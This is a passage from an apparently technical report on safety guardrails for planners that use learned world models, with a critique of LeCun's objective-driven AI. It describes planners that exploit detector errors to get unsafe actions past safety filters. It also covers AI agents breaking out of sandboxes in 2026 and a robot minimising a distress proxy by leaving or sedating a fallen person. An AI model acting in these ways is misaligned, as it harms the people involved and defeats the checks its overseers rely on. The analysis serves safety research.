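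Kim and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't hold for all the candidates at once and applies to the selected plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration data. Their calibration data came from recorded actions of an expert or a controller, not from plans the planner selected. The guarantee also assumes that the map of unsafe areas is conservative, since the tubes cover only errors in the predicted motion. There were no violations in 288 test runs, so the true rate in these settings is probably below about 1 per cent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that rate.

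### Penalties and separate checks

The methods depend on penalties to very different degrees.

| Method | How the rule affects the plan | Allowance for model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Robust CEM | Excludes violating samples from the elites | Worst prediction of an ensemble |
| CAP | Limits the total inflated cost | Uncertainty, scaled by measured costs |
| Auxiliary head | Quadratic penalty | None |
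| Successive convexification | Constraint, with linear penalties on violations | Fixed distance margin |
| SLS² | Hard constraint | Calibrated tube |
| JEPA-Shield | Check on every sample and on the final plan | Calibrated tube |

Only the auxiliary-head result comes from a penalty alone. The two methods with the fewest violations use hard checks, but they are also the only two with calibrated tubes, and their ablations suggest that the tubes account for much of the benefit. A designer could also penalise violations of a tube. With a large enough weight, the penalty would rank samples in nearly the same order as a hard check. The two approaches would differ mainly when no sample passes the check, because a penalised planner executes the least bad plan, while JEPA-Shield falls back on braking that it has already checked.

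Whether a separate check works better than a penalty depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the detector that guided the search. If a missed shortcut from the 1,200-sample example becomes the final plan, a check that uses the same detector will pass it again, while a check whose errors are independent and equally rare will stop it 99 times out of 100. Separation from the planner is not enough by itself, since the learned safety filter that Nath and colleagues tested was separate and failed in every gripper run.

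A check inside the search loses some of this advantage, because the planner can then find samples that exploit errors in both networks. Keeping the check outside the search avoids this but leads to more refusals. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) keeps it outside. CEM plans on an unchanged world model, and a calibrated filter examines each proposed action and brakes if it refuses one. But the robot plans again after braking, which gives the search another attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting an unsafe action past the filter, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63 per cent.

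It is also hard to make the two networks' errors independent when both read the same latent state. If the encoder leaves an obstacle out of that state, as LeWorldModel left out the controlled ball, neither the detector nor the check can detect it. New observations can reveal some prediction errors that both networks missed. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes using these observations during operation to estimate the world model's current error, and lowering the estimated safety of a state accordingly.

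## Guardrail costs in LeCun's objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, wants to build AI systems that plan their actions with a learned world model. He calls the design objective-driven AI, and he expects guardrail costs to keep these systems safe.

### The 2022 position paper

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent made of six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts how actions would change it, and an actor proposes the actions. A cost module gives each predicted state a score, which LeCun calls its energy. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the rest of the system for each task.

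The energy of a state s is a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ·ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ·TCⱼ(s)

The functions ICᵢ are intrinsic costs, which the designers hard-wire. The functions TCⱼ form the critic, a set of trained networks that predict future intrinsic costs and can also represent subgoals. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ.

LeCun's examples of intrinsic costs for a robot include excessive force on its body, dangerous heat and low battery charge. He also suggests curiosity and an aversion to human pain. He counts safety guardrails among the intrinsic costs, and argues that these costs must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

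To plan, the agent searches for the action sequence whose rollout has the lowest total energy. LeCun describes this as essentially model predictive control with a learned world model and a learned cost. All the modules are differentiable, so the search can follow gradients, but he suggests gradient-free methods where the cost is discontinuous.

### From the paper to the talks

The paper mentions guardrails only in passing, but they have their own box in the diagrams of the later talks. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) separates the task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, from the guardrail objective, a set of immutable terms "that ensure safety". The guardrail costs apply to the entire predicted trajectory. He calls the scheme identical to model predictive control and lists search methods ranging from gradient-based methods to tree search.

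In the same talk, LeCun said that AI systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In April 2026, he presented nearly the same diagrams in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) and described an agent that accomplishes its task "subject to safety guardrails". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as warning that acting without predicting the consequences "might be dangerous".

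Part of LeCun's case for objective-driven AI is an argument against language models. If each token, or piece of text, has a probability e of making an answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for e = 0.001 and n = 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. On the same assumptions, a guardrail that misses a danger with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps fails at least once in 63 per cent of runs. The argument therefore applies to planners as much as to language models, unless the planner can recover from its errors and the language model can't.

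LeCun's most recent statements concern AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). On 12 October he said in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering can control such risks (金融界, 2026, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*). At the same event he said that developers can also fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This remark weakens the contrast he drew in 2024 between design and fine-tuning.

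### What the published planners include

EB-JEPA, a library that Terver and colleagues published with LeCun in 2026, is a small working version of the planning loop. In their test, an agent has to get from one room to another past a wall whose position varies. Over 180 episodes for each planner, MPPI succeeded in 97 per cent and CEM in 96 per cent. Their version of MPPI borrows from CEM by keeping only the lowest-cost samples before weighting them exponentially. A guardrail penalty could therefore remove a violating sample completely by pushing it out of that group.

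But the library's planning cost is the distance between the predicted and desired latent states, summed over the rollout, and includes no guardrail. The success rates therefore support the claim that such a planner can do a task, but they do not test the safety claim. The closest test of that claim is by Zhu and colleagues, whose collision penalty reduced collisions but did not eliminate them. Their test used LeWorldModel, which LeCun presents in his 2026 talk as an example of his approach.

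### Price or constraint

If a guardrail is a penalty added to the task cost, a user may assign a task in which breaking the rule lowers the task cost by more than the penalty adds. A linear penalty fails when its weight is below the constraint's Lagrange multiplier for the new task. LeCun sets no upper limit on the task cost, so no finite weight is safe for every task.

Designers can fix this by capping the other costs. If the task, the critic and the other drives together contribute between 0 and 1 per step, and the planner looks 90 steps ahead, as EB-JEPA's does, the total costs of two plans can differ by at most 90, excluding the guardrail. A fixed guardrail penalty of 100 outweighs that difference on any task, including one nobody foresaw.

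LeCun treats constraint satisfaction and energy minimisation as the same kind of reasoning, and formally they can be. Adding an energy term that is zero when a plan obeys the rule and infinite otherwise makes the rule a hard constraint. However, like the logarithmic barrier, this term can't rank plans when all of them break the rule.

The penalty also depends on how the planner handles uncertainty. LeCun's world model can predict several futures for one plan, and he says planning can use either the average case or the worst case. Averaging multiplies the penalty by the probability of a violation, while the worst case applies it in full. But if the planner takes the worst of 20 sampled futures, a 1-in-1,000 accident will appear among them only about 2 per cent of the time.

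### Adjustable weights on fixed functions

LeCun makes the functions ICᵢ immutable but lets the configurator change their weights. Lowering a guardrail's weight from 100 to 10 cuts the penalty for breaking the rule to a tenth without changing the fixed module. Multiplying all the other weights by ten instead would give the same lowest-cost plan.

LeCun recognizes part of this danger and wants the configurator to adjust intrinsic costs only through simple weights, because more complex changes could make the drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". But setting a guardrail's weight to zero would still switch it off. He also calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to set subgoals. Until someone answers that question, designers could prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights.

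### When no plan is safe, or the rules conflict

The actor in the 2022 paper always executes the start of the lowest-energy plan it finds, and LeCun doesn't describe an energy level above which the agent should refuse to act. If every plan breaks a rule and incurs the same fixed penalty, the penalty doesn't affect the choice, so the agent chooses by task performance alone, as in MPPI. A penalty that grows with the size of the violation favours the plan with the smallest one. A designer could add a fallback, such as the braking manoeuvre that JEPA-Shield checks in advance. A fallback is harder to find for an agent halfway through lifting a patient, since stopping there may also be dangerous.

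When two guardrails conflict, the configurator's weights determine which one the agent breaks. A strict order of rules, as in TierCEM, would make that choice explicit.

Conflicts can also arise between levels of planning. LeCun's example is a trip from New York University to Paris, in which an upper level chooses to go to the airport and a lower level finds a taxi. He puts guardrails at both levels. The upper level predicts in less detail, so it may choose a flight that the traveller can catch only if the taxi speeds. The lower level then has to trade off missing its subgoal against breaking the speed limit. In the 2022 paper LeCun suggests optimising all the levels together, which would allow the upper level to choose a later flight.

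Curiosity is a less obvious source of conflict with guardrails. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recommends that a system take actions whose outcomes it can't predict reliably, so that it can correct its world model. Near a hazard, a guardrail should discourage such actions, as CAP does by raising the cost of uncertain predictions. If an unfamiliar area carries a curiosity reward of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 2, the agent has a net incentive of 1 to enter it. In a 2023 talk at MIT, LeCun listed both preventing bad plans in uncertain regions and designing objectives for curiosity as unsolved problems.

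### Acting without planning

LeCun's agent sometimes acts without planning. In what he calls Mode-1, a policy network computes an action directly from the current state, without using the world model or the cost. The agent trains this network to imitate its earlier plans, so it can choose familiar actions much faster.

The guardrails then influence an action only through the examples the network learned from. Suppose the plans pass a pillar with 10 centimetres to spare, and the network copies them with an error whose standard deviation is 5 centimetres. Its paths will hit the pillar about 2 per cent of the time.

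LeCun already allows a Mode-1 agent to predict the next state so that it can improve the world model by comparing the prediction with what happens. A simple repair would be to run the guardrail on that prediction before the agent acts, which would make the guardrail a one-step safety filter.

### A fixed module and a changing latent state

An intrinsic cost takes the latent state as input, and an encoder that keeps learning can change what the numbers in that state mean. Suppose the first number tracks the clearance to the pillar, the second tracks something unrelated, and the guardrail uses the first. Further training then rotates the two numbers by 30 degrees, so the new first number is 0.87 times the old first minus 0.5 times the old second. If the robot is touching the pillar and the old second number was −1, the guardrail receives a clearance of 0.5 instead of 0.

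The training objective does little to keep the latent coordinates fixed. EB-JEPA can train with a regulariser called SIGReg, which pushes the latent states toward a Gaussian distribution that is equally wide in every direction. Rotating every latent state and adjusting the predictor to match changes neither the prediction error nor the shape of that distribution. The world model can therefore stay just as accurate while a fixed guardrail becomes wrong. Large rotations may be rare during ordinary training, but there is no reason to expect a model retrained from scratch to use the same coordinates.

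Designers can avoid the problem by freezing the encoder, as DINO-WM does, but then the agent can't learn to see new things. They can also retrain the detector along with the encoder, using the same labelled examples of violations each time so that the rule stays fixed even as the network applying it changes. For a few rules, such as a limit on force, the world model can predict a physical sensor's reading, whose meaning doesn't change.

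### The case for the proposal

All these faults have known repairs, and guardrail costs have advantages over training alone. A cost is a separate function that engineers can inspect, test on recorded states and log during operation. If the agent breaks a rule, engineers can tell from the log whether the agent predicted the violation and accepted the penalty, or failed to predict it. Those two failures need different repairs, and they are much harder to tell apart in a network that turns inputs directly into actions.

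The guardrail also applies at run time to whatever plan the agent is considering. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun complains that developers can fine-tune a language model on common questions, but a long tail of others always remains. A planner can check an action it was never trained on against the guardrail, as long as its world model and detector still work for that action.

The architecture also does not require planners to simply add up the costs. The phrase "subject to safety guardrails" normally describes constraints, and designers can add filters, strict priorities and calibrated margins without changing the rest of the architecture. JEPA-Shield, which added calibrated checks to LeWorldModel and had no violations in its tests, is better evidence for LeCun's general approach than any published result that uses only a penalty.

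Tests with language-model agents give more mixed support to LeCun's view that agents should predict the consequences of their actions. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model as the world model for an agent that operates a computer, and finds that prediction helps to recognise long-term risks. It attributes its failures to limits in the guardrail's reasoning and in the quality of the safety policy the guardrail was given. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) finds that relying more on predictions doesn't steadily improve safety. Using predictions to restrict the agent's actions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the restrictions could reduce the number of tasks completed.

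### Byrnes's objection

The best-known criticism of LeCun's proposal concerns the quality of the policy. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to AI that is controllable and kind, but only if someone solves the hard technical problem of how to write the intrinsic cost. For instance, LeCun names a drive to find human pain unpleasant but gives no function to compute it.

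An obvious guardrail cost shows why this is hard. Suppose a home robot's guardrail adds a penalty of ρ for every minute of human distress its camera shows. A person has fallen, and helping them up will take ten painful minutes. The robot could instead leave the room, which has a higher task cost because its work there would stay undone.

| Plan | Task cost | Minutes of visible distress | Total at ρ = 1 | Total at ρ = 2 |
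|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the person up | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Leave the room | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Raising the guardrail weight ρ from 1 to 2 makes the behaviour worse, because the robot leaves instead of helping. A hard constraint against visible distress would rule out helping whatever the task cost.

One reader replied to the post that the intrinsic cost receives latent states, not raw images, which complicates some of the failures Byrnes described. This fixes the example here if the latent state still represents the person after the robot has left. If the person would lie there for an hour, leaving has a total cost of 20 + 60ρ, and helping has a lower total cost at every weight. But a third plan, sedating the person without asking, might have a task cost of 8 and cause only one minute of distress. Its total cost is lower than that of helping whenever ρ is above a third.

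Byrnes objected that latent states change as the system learns, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed. He added that people would have to label these states as good or bad, and the right label can depend on what the AI is attending to. For example, if someone feels physically well but is distressed, a state that represents their comfort should have low energy, and one that represents their distress should have high energy. To label such states correctly, people would need to know what the network is representing.

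Readers suggested two ways around this. Separate networks could translate latent states into text that people can read. Alternatively, the upper levels of the world model could learn so slowly that they are effectively fixed within each version of the system, with the intrinsic cost updated only between versions. The second suggestion largely solves the problem of shifting coordinates, but neither defines harm. The translating networks could also make mistakes that a planner would exploit, just as it exploits a detector's errors.

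### Enforcing a rule and choosing it

Caps, strict priorities, filters and calibrated margins all make an agent obey its violation measure v more reliably, but they don't improve v itself. When the obstacle is a pillar, this hardly matters, because v is a distance that everyone would measure the same way. But the home robot's v was a poor measure of what its designers cared about, so a better planner would only have found the bad plan more often.

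LeCun's diagnosis of the 2026 break-ins illustrates the difference. Forlini quotes him as saying the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". A perfect planner with the same objective could have done the same. A guardrail against break-ins needs a function that separates unauthorised access from ordinary use, but the same network request can be either, depending on who has given permission. If the latent state doesn't represent permission, no function of that state can make the distinction.

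Designers could try to learn v from people. In the 2022 paper, an agent can watch experts and infer the objective their behaviour seems to optimise, but LeCun puts this objective in the trainable critic, not the immutable module. To use it as a fixed guardrail, designers would have to freeze it, including any mistakes in it. In the 2023 talk, LeCun still listed learning cost modules as an unsolved problem.

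In the same talk he proposed to solve alignment "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems", and compared designing objectives to making laws. Legislators also write rules for people and companies whose actions they can't foresee, and amend them when someone finds a loophole. An immutable guardrail can't change while the system is running, so corrections have to be made between versions. This works for failures that appear in the sandbox and do little damage there. The home robot's flaw would appear only if a test included a fall. If the sandbox leaks, as LeCun says the ones in 2026 did, errors made during testing can affect the outside world.
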